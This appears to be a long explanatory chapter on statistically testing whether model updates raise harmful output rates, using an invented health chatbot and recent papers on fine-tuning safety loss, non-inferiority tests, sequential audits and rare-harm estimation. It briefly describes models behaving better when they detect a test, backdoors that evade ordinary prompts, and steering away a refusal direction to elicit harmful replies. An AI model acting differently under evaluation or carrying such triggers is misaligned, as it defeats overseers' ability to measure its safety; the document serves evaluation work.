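Fine-tuning can make a model better at a task but less safe, even when the training content is harmless. In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on questions and answers about telecommunications. Its accuracy on telecom questions rose from 29.0% to 38.7%, but the share of its replies to 125 harmful telecom prompts that a model judge classified as unsafe also rose, from 2.3% to 28.0%.

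New content in the training data seems to matter more than the training process. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that training a model on its own answers to two sets of ordinary questions did much less damage than training it on harmless answers that people had written to the same questions.

The choice of training examples also affects how much fine-tuning weakens safety. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) score harmless-looking training examples by how far each pushes a model's activations away from refusal and towards compliance. They report that fine-tuning on high-scoring examples weakened safety significantly, while low-scoring ones largely preserved it. They also found that after ordinary fine-tuning, a model could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones internally but was more likely to comply.

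Their score measures how far a model moves towards compliance. A divergence between outputs measures only how much they differ, so even a large divergence on harmful prompts could mean either that the model complies more often or that it merely rewords its refusals.

Harm may not grow in proportion to how far a model moves in a harmful direction. In the preprint *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured movement in a model's weights instead of its outputs. They found a "danger" direction by training a model on harmful replies, then tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B along that direction as it trained on 5,000 ordinary instructions. The first 6 units of movement lowered its safety score only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score fell below 1. Extrapolating in a straight line from the early results would have badly underestimated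 the later drop.

### Averages that hide failures on a few prompts

A small average divergence on harmful prompts can conceal large changes on some of them. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove this in *Beyond Average Safety*, where they measure safety degradation as the fall in the log-probability of a desired safe reply. If a company accepts an average fall of 0.05 nats, the log-probability could fall by 1.25 nats on 4% of prompts and stay the same on the rest, because 0.04 × 1.25 = 0.05. On the affected prompts, the safe reply would be 29% as likely as before. The same argument applies to KL divergence and any other quantity that can't be negative.

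Their remedy is a chance constraint, which limits how many prompts may get much worse. In their main experiments, at most 5% of the safety examples may lose more than 0.1 nats. A count of failures is unsuitable for training because it changes in jumps, so they use a smoother function that is never lower than the true share of failures. Training proceeds normally unless the next step would raise this function too quickly. The method then makes the smallest correction that prevents it.

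Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on three models, using fine-tuning data that was half harmful, and reported that it consistently outperformed existing defences. The method calculates each correction from a small batch of examples, so sampling error can still let the model exceed the limit. It also controls the model's behaviour only on the safety examples it is given, so a kind of emergency missing from that set would have no protection.

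The proof shows only that an average can hide failures. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a preprint by Kaplan (2026), gives evidence that this happens in practice. Its initial trial covered seven kinds of behaviour. After fine-tuning on harmful advice, the overall score didn't change, but the score for one of the seven fell by about 18 percentage points. That estimate came from very few questions, so Kaplan wrote new ones for the main study.

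### Harmful training that reasoning conceals

Kaplan uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or declining power it doesn't need. In the main study, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions, varied the share of subtly harmful answers in the training data, and compared each resulting model with one trained only on correct advice. Another language model classified the replies.

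Kaplan ran every version twice to find the noise floor. Two runs of the same version typically differed by about 3 percentage points on questions about self-interest. The 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

The smallest change the test could reliably detect depended on the model and on whether it reasoned before answering. With 30 questions in six wordings each, this minimum was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning, and roughly 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama. With a separate set of 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points.

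Training on harmful advice had a much larger effect than training on correct advice. With reasoning on, the original Qwen gave the desired answer to 95.6% of the self-interest questions, compared with 96.6% after training on correct advice and 84.5% after training on harmful advice. But most of the effect did not appear with reasoning on, as the results for different training mixtures show.

| Harmful share of Qwen's training data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
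|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in self-interest score, reasoning on (points) | 0 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change in self-interest score, reasoning off (points) | 0 | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical advice, reasoning off | 0% | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

(The fall of 4.7 points is smaller than the 8 points that the test could reliably detect in that comparison.)

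When 75% of the training data was harmful, switching off reasoning raised the rate of harmful medical advice from 2% to 42% without any change to the weights. Measurements of Qwen's internal activations shifted steadily as the harmful share of the data increased, which suggests that training had changed the model all along. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. Meaningless filler text in place of the reasoning had perhaps half as much effect, so the content of the reasoning can't fully explain this. Kaplan found no sign that the model was reasoning harmfully and then disguising its answer.

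This is a single-author study of two small models that Kaplan deliberately damaged, so the figures may not apply to larger models or ordinary updates. The true rates of harmful advice are probably higher than reported, because the classifier caught only 77% of medical answers known to be harmful. Still, operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money. An operator who measured both divergence and harm only with reasoning on would have had almost no warning of how the same model behaves with it off.

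### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

A large measured change can also look like harm when it isn't. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of generated code that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took these figures as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

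Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the reply from running as written. The test didn't check whether the code inside the marks was correct. The prime number test was flawed too, because every number in it was prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried numbers that weren't prime, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime".

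On a test with two possible answers, each correct equally often, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. If it switched to always giving the other answer, every output would change but the score would stay the same. The volume of change would be the largest possible, and f would be one half.

Despite the critics' objections, the model's behaviour had changed, though much less than the first figures suggested. Chen and his co-authors later added numbers that weren't prime and reported accuracy of 84% for the March version and 51% for the June version. They attributed part of the fall to the June version responding less to instructions to reason step by step. Kaplan also notes that the study measured how often a single version gave a different answer when asked the same question again. The rates were 2.8% and 7.0%, so noise could explain only a small part of the original result.

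### When a divergence can predict harm

A divergence helps predict harm when someone has measured both on earlier changes of the same kind, using the prompts on which the harm occurs. Suppose the invented chatbot's owner quantizes the old model to several levels of precision, tests every copy on the same emergency prompts, and finds that copies with an average total variation of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 per token give wrong advice 2.4%, 2.8% and 3.2% of the time. Each extra 0.01 of total variation then adds about 0.2 percentage points to the original 2%, so the error rate reaches the 3% tolerance at a total variation of 0.05.

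The company should check this line on a copy left out of the calibration, since the damage may accelerate, as Wang and colleagues found. It should look at the worst prompts as well as the average. The threshold would then apply to other copies of this model quantized by the same method. The two pruned copies of Gemma show that even another compression method may need its own calibration. Fine-tuning, a new system prompt or a different reasoning setting would need one too.

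Calibration takes a lot of data when the harm is uncommon. Even with 10,000 replies from each copy, the difference between 2.4% and 2.8% has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the company could barely distinguish the two copies. Calibration makes sense if the company expects to produce dozens of similar copies and wants a quick way to reject the worst. For a single update, it would do better to use those replies to measure the harm directly.

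## Testing whether harmful outputs have become more common

To decide on a release, the company needs to know whether harmful outputs have become more common than it can accept. The most direct way to find out is to run both models on the same prompts and count. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, describe a procedure in which the old model stays in service unless the evidence clears the new one. For the invented health chatbot, it would go roughly as follows:

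1. Keep an exact copy of the old model, so that a failed test has an obvious consequence.
2. Finish all training and tuning of the new model, then freeze it.
3. Draw fresh prompts for every slice, leaving out any that helped to build or choose the new model.
4. Run both models on every prompt, with the settings and system prompt that users will get.
5. Score both replies without revealing which model wrote them, and correct for the judge's errors where necessary.
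6. In each slice, calculate the rise in the harm rate and how much larger the true rise could plausibly be.
7. Release the new model only if it passes in every slice. Otherwise keep the old one, and collect new prompts before trying again.

The outcome depends heavily on what "passes" means.

### Three rules that disagree

Suppose the old model gives a harmful reply to 20 of 1,000 emergency prompts and the new model to 26. The harm rates are 2.0% and 2.6%, so the measured rise is 0.6 percentage points, and the tolerance is 1 point. If the company treats the two sets of replies as separate samples, the standard error of the rise is

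√(0.020 × 0.980 / 1,000 + 0.026 × 0.974 / 1,000) = 0.0067,

or 0.67 points. Moving 1.645 standard errors in each direction gives one-sided 95% bounds of −0.5 and 1.7 points.

| Rule for the invented chatbot | Figure that must not exceed 1 point | Value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | Measured rise | 0.6 | Release |
| No harm detected | Lower bound of the rise | −0.5 | Release |
| Non-inferiority | Upper bound of the rise | 1.7 | Keep the old model |

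The point-estimate rule ignores sampling error. The "no harm detected" rule blocks an update only if someone can show that it increases harmful outputs by more than the tolerance. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that any increase is within the tolerance. Here the data are compatible with a rise of 1.7 points, or 17 extra harmful outputs a day, when the company had agreed to accept 10.

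Zhang and colleagues calculate how much the choice can matter. They take a new model whose average score is 0.20 below the old one's, four times the tolerance of 0.05, and assume normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.10. The "no harm detected" rule releases this model 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority rule releases it less than 0.1% of the time. (By the same arithmetic, the point-estimate rule would release it about 7% of the time.)

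Less data makes the weak rule easier to pass, so a company that uses it has an incentive to test less. With a quarter of the sample, the standard error in this example doubles and the company releases the model about 81% of the time.

The strict rule has a cost too, because it blocks good updates when the sample is small. If the new chatbot's true harm rate were 2%, exactly the same as the old one's, a test with 1,000 prompts per model would approve it only about half the time. For an 80% chance of approval, the number of prompts per model is approximately

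n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (τ − q + p)²,

where p and q are the true harm rates of the old and new models and τ is the tolerance. That gives about 2,400 prompts for an unchanged harm rate, or two and a half days of emergency conversations. If the true rise were 0.6 points, the company would need about 17,000. The formula also assumes enough harmful replies to count, which rarer harms won't supply.

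Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried their procedure on small networks that read handwritten digits. Every candidate failed in all five runs, even in a follow-up where further training had raised average accuracy. They had only 35 to 37 test images per digit. With so few, the all-purpose bound they used adds about 41 percentage points to any measured fall in accuracy, which made a tolerance of 3 points unreachable. A test designed for yes-or-no scores would have given a tighter bound, but no test could have shown much with 36 images. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that language-model updates can pass with a realistic amount of testing.

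### Equivalence

A non-inferiority test checks only whether an increase in harmful outputs larger than the tolerance can be ruled out. An equivalence test uses two one-sided tests to rule out a decrease that large as well. Release decisions rarely require this, since fewer harmful outputs would not be a reason to hold back a release. Equivalence tests are useful for supporting a claim that a change made no practical difference, for instance that old test results still apply.

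Gringras used equivalence tests with a margin of 2 points to study scaffolds, the software that lets a model work through a task in several steps. One common scaffold, ReAct, lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points. The drop was statistically significant (p = 0.017) but also equivalent to zero within the margin, so it was probably real and probably too small to matter by the standard he had set in advance. According to Gringras, equivalence tests can distinguish evidence that a change does no harm from a lack of evidence that it does.

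### What pairing adds

The calculation for the chatbot wasted information, because both models had answered the same prompts. If they both fail on the same difficult prompts, those failures cancel out of the comparison. Suppose that both models gave a harmful reply to 16 of the 1,000 prompts, the old model alone to another 4, and the new model alone to another 10. Write b for the number of prompts on which only the new model was harmful and c for the number on which only the old one was. The standard error of the rise is then

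√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n,

which is 0.37 points instead of 0.67. The upper bound falls from 1.7 to 1.2 points. The update still fails, but if 0.6 were the true rise, the company would now need about 5,400 prompts for an 80% chance of approval instead of 17,000.

Pairing also protects against changes in conditions during the test. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns against running every trial of one system in the morning and every trial of the other in the afternoon, because a background change can then look like a difference between the systems. He recommends running both systems under each condition, in random order. For the chatbot, that means sending each prompt to both models at about the same time and randomizing which model receives it first.

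He also warns against counting repeated measurements as independent ones, as when a researcher simulates a million network packets in a single run and claims a sample of a million. The chatbot's testers could make the same mistake by generating ten replies to each of 100 prompts and claiming a sample of 1,000. If all ten of a model's replies to a given prompt always received the same verdict, the real sample would be 100, and the upper bound on a measured rise of 0.6 points would be 4.1 points without pairing. The safe method is to average the scores for each prompt, then calculate the standard error across prompts.

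### The behavioural shift audit

The tests described so far fix the number of prompts in advance. In practice, people look at the results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear, which makes a wrong conclusion more likely. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) simulated a tester who recalculates an ordinary 95% bound after every five prompts and approves the update as soon as it passes. The tester wrongly approved 33% of updates that were right at the limit, instead of the intended 5%.

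Richter and colleagues avoid this problem with a test that treats evidence as winnings from a series of bets. It works like this:

1. Both models answer a prompt, and a scoring function gives each reply a score between 0 and 1. Call the old model's score b and the new model's b′.
2. A small neural network, φ, converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. It has learned from earlier prompts to give higher numbers to scores typical of the old model.
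3. The betting score for the prompt is [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε, where ε is the tolerance.
4. The bettor's wealth starts at 1, and each betting score multiplies it.
5. If the wealth reaches 20, the test declares a shift larger than the tolerance. Otherwise the network trains on the new scores too, and the process repeats with the next prompt.

A simplified version for the chatbot scores a reply 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't, sets the tolerance to zero, and fixes φ at 0.25 for a harmless reply and −0.25 for a harmful one. The wealth grows by half when only the new model's reply is harmful, halves when only the old model's is, and stays the same when both replies get the same score. Eight prompts on which only the new model's reply is harmful would take the wealth from 1 to 25.6 and raise the alarm. If there were also one prompt on which only the old model's reply was harmful, it would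 take ten such prompts instead of eight.

The harmful update raises the rate of wrong advice on emergency prompts from 2% to 6%. With that increase, the value of this bet would typically reach 20 after about 280 prompts if the two models' errors were independent.

The threshold of 20 comes from the 5% error rate, since 1/20 is 5%. The distance between the models is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If this distance is no greater than ε, the betting score's numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is at most e^ε. Each bet is therefore fair or unfavourable, whatever the network has learned. By Ville's inequality (1939), wealth that starts at 1 and can't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Because this limit holds over the whole test, the tester can check the wealth after each prompt and stop at any time. Statisticians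 call this kind of wealth process an e-process.

The test measures distance on a different scale from percentage points. In the simplified version, the distance is half the change in the harm rate, so a tolerance of 1 percentage point corresponds to an ε of 0.005. That tolerance would raise the typical number of prompts needed from about 280 to about 520.

Richter and colleagues first used the test to look for toxicity in three open models they had fine-tuned on unsafe replies, saving ten versions of each. With a tolerance of zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test flagged even the least changed versions of Llama 3 8B in almost 80% of runs. When they compared a model with itself, fewer than 5% of runs gave a false alarm.

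They then trained Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, and all five versions became more toxic on average. The worst, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

To set the tolerance, they measured distances between variants of the same model. Changing the sampling settings, including raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2, moved Llama 3's toxicity scores by 0.0038. With this as the tolerance, the test still detected all five versions. The loosest tolerance they used was 0.076, the distance to the model trained to refuse less. For translation, they used 0.0072, the distance between prompts with and without worked examples.

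All of these tolerances depend on someone accepting certain variants as harmless, and changing the temperature may not be harmless. The estimated distances also kept growing as the researchers used more data, so a tolerance measured on a few hundred prompts may not apply to a longer test.

The test counts improvements as shifts, so it can raise an alarm when a model gets better. In the translation experiment, it compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a much better translator, and raised an alarm in nearly every run after only 100 prompts. The chatbot's owner could avoid such alarms by betting only that harm has become more common, as in the simplified version, where wealth tends to grow only if that is true.

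A larger problem for a release decision is that the lack of an alarm doesn't show that an update is safe. If the company releases every update that doesn't raise an alarm, it is still using the "no harm detected" rule, only with better statistics. To get a non-inferiority test, it would have to bet instead that the rise is smaller than the tolerance. Reaching 20 would then be grounds for release.

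### Labelling only the disagreements

Human labels are often the most expensive part of comparing two models, and many of them are unnecessary. If both models give the same answer, it is equally harmful from both, so labeling it can't reveal a difference between them. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) bases a sequential test on this fact.

The rise in the harm rate can't exceed the share of prompts on which the models disagree. Suppose the simplified chatbot from earlier, which has only three possible replies, always gives the most probable one. If the data show that the two models choose different replies on fewer than 1% of emergency prompts, the rise must be within the tolerance of 1 point, and nobody needs to label any replies. If they disagree on 5%, people need to review only 50 of every 1,000 prompts.

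They can label just a sample of those 50. If the company gives each disagreement a one-in-four chance of being labelled, each labelled case counts four times. An automated judge can choose which disagreements are more likely to go to a human, as long as the company records the probabilities. A bad judge wastes labels but doesn't invalidate the result. The result is invalid if the outcome influences which replies get labelled, for example if the company labels a reply because a user complained about it.

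Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of models, most of them small classifiers and 70 of them language models fine-tuned to classify text. With a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of the tests on acceptable updates needed no labels. Where the models disagreed too often for that, the tests used a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling everything. The test caught 98.6% of updates that lowered accuracy by 2 points or more and raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities.

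His guarantee doesn't cover open-ended replies scored by a judge, so it doesn't apply to most chatbots. Free-text replies rarely match exactly, so the company would first have to sort them into categories such as "seek care now" and "wait", and sorting errors could make a real disagreement look like agreement.

### Declaring where an update may act

Many updates are meant to change some answers. If the chatbot's owner retrains it to give better advice about medicine doses, the old and new models will often disagree on those questions, and the overall disagreement rate will be too high to certify anything. The owner may still want to show that advice on everything else stayed the same.

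Usama and Qadir propose that the developer commit, before training, to a "declared change envelope", a region of prompts where the update may change the model's decisions. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the definition so that nobody can change the region afterwards to fit the results. Every changed decision outside the region counts as leakage. Testing for leakage needs no labels because it only compares the model's decisions before and after the update.

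To show that leakage is below 2%, for example, the developer can use a reversed bet of the kind described above. The simplest bet is that no decision outside the region has changed. Each unchanged decision multiplies the wealth by 1/0.98, which takes it past 20 after 149 prompts, but one changed decision reduces it to zero. Usama and Qadir therefore spread the starting wealth over several bets, which raises the number of prompts needed to 172 for an update with no leakage. An update with 1% leakage typically needs about 1,070.

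Most of the trained updates would have failed. After training on medical questions, Qwen2.5 7B changed 9.9% of its decisions outside medicine, while running the old model in different batches changed only 0.7%. Overall accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, but that figure doesn't show that 7.7% of the non-medical decisions switched between right and wrong.

Another update was supposed to teach the model to classify science and technology news as business. It changed 21.8% of decisions outside news classification, largely because the model had become more likely to answer C. Shuffling the answer options during training reduced that share to 7.9%.

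Across 256 trained variants, leakage was strongly correlated with the KL divergence from the old model on prompts outside the region (rank correlation 0.94). This was a reason to penalise the divergence during training, using unlabelled prompts in the same format as real use. With a strong penalty, leakage fell to 1.4% for the medical update and 1.1% for the news update, though the medical update may have lost part of its small gain in accuracy. Both updates could then pass a test with a limit of 5%.

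A 5% limit is not very reassuring for the chatbot. If emergency prompts lie outside the declared region, then even if leakage were no more common in emergencies than elsewhere, the limit would allow up to 50 changed decisions a day, all of which could be harmful. The method also counts beneficial changes as leakage. It doesn't work for open-ended chat, where running the unchanged model in different batches altered the substance of 11% to 21% of replies, and no update passed. The certificate is most useful to supplement a harm test for a system whose replies can be reduced to a choice.

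### Many slices and repeated attempts

A pooled result can hide harm in one group. Gringras found that, on sycophancy questions, a scaffold that splits a task into parts lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points but raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An average across models would have shown almost no effect. Pooling results across users' languages or symptoms can hide harm in the same way, so the procedure requires a pass in every group.

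Testing many slices affects the weak and strict rules in opposite ways. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that worsened one slice by 0.022, just beyond the 0.020 tolerance, and improved all the others. Each slice had 512 examples.

| Share of trials that released the harmful update | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| No harm detected, 5% divided by the number of slices | 93% | 99% | 99.7% |
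| Non-inferiority, 5% in every slice | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Non-inferiority, 5% divided by the number of slices | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.05% |

Testers who look for harm in 32 slices usually apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by 32. This makes them more likely to miss harmful updates. Non-inferiority tests don't need the correction if the only decision is whether to release the update, and release requires passing in every slice. A harmful update would have to pass in the slice it harmed, which has at most a 5% chance of happening however many other slices there are.

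The company still needs to divide the error rate among the slices if it wants a separate verdict on each one and wants all the verdicts to be right at once, which is why Balachandran does so.

More slices also make it harder for a good update to pass. An update with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent slices has only a 35% chance of passing all ten. The company should therefore choose slices that could differ in harm, and test enough prompts in each.

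Repeated attempts are riskier than extra slices. If an update fails, the company may adjust it and test again on the same prompts until a version passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. Testing each at the 5% level and releasing any that passed let a harmful one through in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the significance level by 100, to 0.05% per candidate, reduced this to 3.0%.

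Alternatively, the company can rank the candidates using separate development data, test them in that order, each at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. A harmful candidate can then pass only if the first harmful one in the list passes by chance. The simplest option is to choose one candidate using development data and test only that one. If it fails, the next attempt needs new prompts and its own share of the error budget.

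### Prompts that no longer represent real use

All these tests assume that the models respond to the test prompts as they would to similar prompts from users. Training can make this assumption false. Suppose half of the 1,000 emergency prompts were in the new chatbot's training data, with correct answers. It might now give no wrong advice on those 500 and wrong advice on 4% of the rest. The measured harm rate would be 2%, the same as the old model's, but users with new questions would get wrong advice twice as often as before. Testing more prompts from the same source would make the company more confident in the 2% figure without correcting the error.

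The remedy is to collect test prompts after training ends, or to set some aside beforehand. Usama and Qadir held back 11,951 queries until they had finished developing their method. They then retrained 13 updates and tested them on these queries. Twelve passed at the 5% limit, and the one that failed had also failed during development.

Test prompts can also differ from real ones in form. Gringras gave models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options, and safety scores changed by about 5 points on one benchmark and about 20 on another. Some of that difference comes from the different scoring methods the two formats need, not from the models' behaviour. Still, multiple-choice questions about chest pain would be a poor way to test how a model responds to messages from frightened people.

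A model might even behave better when it detects a test. A larger sample wouldn't correct for this, because every reply would still be collected during the test. Tests can also miss backdoors, which make a model misbehave only on rare, specific inputs that may never appear among ordinary prompts. Richter and colleagues note that their audit isn't designed to find them.

Shadow testing reduces the risk that the new model will recognize the test prompts. The company sends the new model copies of live conversations while users see only the old model's replies, so the prompts are real and can't have been in the training data. But the user's next message always responds to the old model. If the new model's first reply would have led someone to play down their symptoms, a shadow test won't show what the new model would have said next.

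## Estimating rare harms and forecasting their rate in use

A release test works only if its sample contains enough harmful replies to count. The harmful update to the invented health chatbot raises the harm rate across all its traffic from 2 to 6 per 100,000 conversations. A sample of 10,000 conversations could easily contain no harmful reply from either model.

### How many conversations the company needs

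Suppose the company samples n conversations with each model. If the true harm rates are p and q, the measured difference between them has a standard error of

√{[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / n}.

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Chance pulls the measured difference more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one 20% of the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, standard errors. Solving for n gives

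n = 2.80² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)².

For rates of 2 and 6 per 100,000, the formula gives about 390,000 random conversations per model. For rates of 2% and 6% on emergency prompts, it gives about 370 prompts per model, though the permutation test described earlier is slightly more conservative and needs roughly 400. The formula also reproduces a figure in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), which calculates that telling 1% from 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per model.

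The large sample provides about as much information on this harm as the small one, because only about 390 of its 390,000 random conversations describe an emergency, and the harm can't occur in the rest.

Smaller increases require much larger samples. Detecting a rise from 2 to 3 per 100,000, which is the company's tolerance, would take about 3.9 million random conversations per model, or about 3,800 emergency prompts.

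These figures are for a perfect judge. With the imperfect judge from the earlier example, detecting the harmful update would take about 12.6 million random conversations per model instead of 390,000. On emergency prompts, the number needed rises only from about 370 to 430.

### From the slice back to all traffic

To convert results from slices into a rate for the whole service, the company weights each slice by its share of conversations:

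overall harm rate = Σ (slice's share of conversations × harm rate in the slice).

For the chatbot, only emergencies contribute to the overall rate, so a rate of 6% on emergency prompts becomes 6 per 100,000 overall. The standard error also shrinks by a factor of 1,000. With 1,000 emergency prompts, the standard error is 0.75 percentage points on those prompts and 0.75 per 100,000 overall.

Prompts within a slice also need weights that reflect how often each kind occurs in use. Suppose testers write 500 prompts about chest pain and 500 about severe allergic reactions, and the old model gives wrong advice on 1% of the chest-pain prompts and 11% of the allergy prompts. The plain average is 6%. If nine in ten real emergencies involve chest pain and the rest involve severe allergic reactions, the rate in use is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11%, or 2%.

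Weighting can't correct for emergencies that are missing from the slice. Suppose the company uses a classifier to find emergency conversations, and it catches 800 of the 1,000 each day. The chatbot gives wrong advice in 2% of those, but in 10% of the 200 that the classifier misses because their wording is unusual. The company would count 16 harmful outputs a day in the slice, when there are really 36. A more inclusive classifier would miss fewer emergencies, but they would make up a smaller share of the slice. If the classifier let through 10,000 conversations a day, including nearly all the emergencies, detecting a tripling in the rate of harmful outputs would take about 3,900 prompts per model.

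### What zero failures prove

For the most serious harms, a company may find no failures at all. If the true harm rate is p, the chance that n independent replies include no harmful ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the harm rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. After 1,000 clean replies, the upper bound is about 0.3%. That bound allows about 3 harmful outputs a day if the replies were to emergency prompts, but 3,000 a day if they came from random conversations. A chatbot that gave wrong advice in every emergency would have a 37% chance of giving no harmful replies in 1,000 random conversations.

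How much a clean result should change someone's mind depends on how likely it was under each harm rate they are considering. If the harm rate on emergency prompts is 6%, the chance of a clean result on 50 of them is 4.5%. If the rate is 2%, the chance is 36%. The clean result should therefore cut the odds that the rate is 6% rather than 2% by a factor of eight. A clean result on 50 random conversations would leave those odds almost unchanged.

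Kaur calculates how many clean, independent replies it takes to meet two standards of evidence.

| Harm rate in question | Replies for a clean result to have less than a 5% chance at that rate | Replies to shift the odds tenfold towards half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight safety test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to estimate a harm rate of 1% but not one of 0.1%. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 harmful requests, so a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of producing no harmful outputs on it.

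Whether one harmful reply is stronger evidence than none depends on the rates being compared. Suppose someone tests a model on 520 prompts to learn whether its harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. At 1%, they should expect about five harmful replies, so finding only one favours the lower rate, though less strongly than finding none would. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful reply favours the higher rate and is stronger evidence than none would be.

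The table's figures apply to independent replies, but many test sets contain families of similar prompts. If 1,000 prompts come from 40 templates with 25 variants each, and the correlation between results within a template is 0.1, they carry about as much information as 294 independent prompts. The upper bound after a clean result would then rise from 0.3% to roughly 1%.

What the testers counted also matters. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a reply scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five replies per prompt, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful replies. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that can produce a harmful reply, but not the share of replies that are harmful, which is what users experience.

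Red-teaming, where people or software try to make a model misbehave, requires a different calculation. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the previous reply, has made one attempt, not a hundred. If such an attempt would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed attempt divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If it would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failed attempt cuts those odds by only a third. Testers can measure the success rate on dangerous models by attacking a reference model known to have the harmful ability, but Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports this rate.

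These bounds don't apply to prompts that differ from the test prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real messages. Because the real messages came from ordinary use, this is weak evidence about attacks, but it shows that finding no harmful outputs on these test sets can't support a claim about ordinary conversations.

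### Making harmful replies common on purpose

Some harmful replies are so rare, even on the most dangerous prompts, that sampling the model directly would take too long. Importance sampling estimates their probability by sampling from a different model that produces them more often, then correcting for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it to one prompt at a time:

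1. Run the model on harmful and harmless requests, and average its internal activations for each group. The difference between the averages is a direction associated with refusal.
2. Make a steered copy by partly removing that direction from the activations while the model writes. The copy complies with harmful requests more often.
3. Sample k replies from the steered copy and have a judge score each as harmful (h = 1) or not (h = 0).
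4. Weight each reply x by p(x)/q(x), where p is its probability under the original model and q its probability under the steered copy.
5. Average the weighted scores over all the replies:

estimate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose the old chatbot answers a particular emergency prompt harmfully once in 10,000 replies, always with the words "wait until tomorrow", and the steered copy gives that reply 20% of the time. Each harmful reply has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2, or 0.0005. In a sample of 500 replies from the steered copy, about 100 will be harmful, so the estimate will be about 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.0001, which is the true rate. The standard error is about 9% of that rate. To get the same precision from the old chatbot, the company would need 1.25 million replies.

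This method fails mainly when the two models differ too much in which harmful replies they favor. Suppose the original model has two harmful replies, "wait until tomorrow" with probability 0.00001 and "sleep it off" with probability 0.00009, for a total of 0.0001. The steered copy gives "wait until tomorrow" 20% of the time but "sleep it off" only 0.02% of the time. About nine times in ten, a sample of 500 replies from the steered copy will contain no "sleep it off", and the estimate will be about 0.00001, ten times too low. If "sleep it off" appears once, its large weight raises the estimate to about 0.0009, nine times too high. The estimates are right on average, but each one is badly wrong, and the low ones look more precise than they are.

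The steered copy must give some probability to every reply the original model could produce. If it could never produce "sleep it off", for example, every estimate would be too low. Angell and colleagues ensure this by blending the two models' probabilities at each token, or by letting the steered copy write the opening and the original model write the rest. Stronger steering produces more harmful replies but also a worse mismatch with the original model, so they search for the settings that give the most stable estimates.

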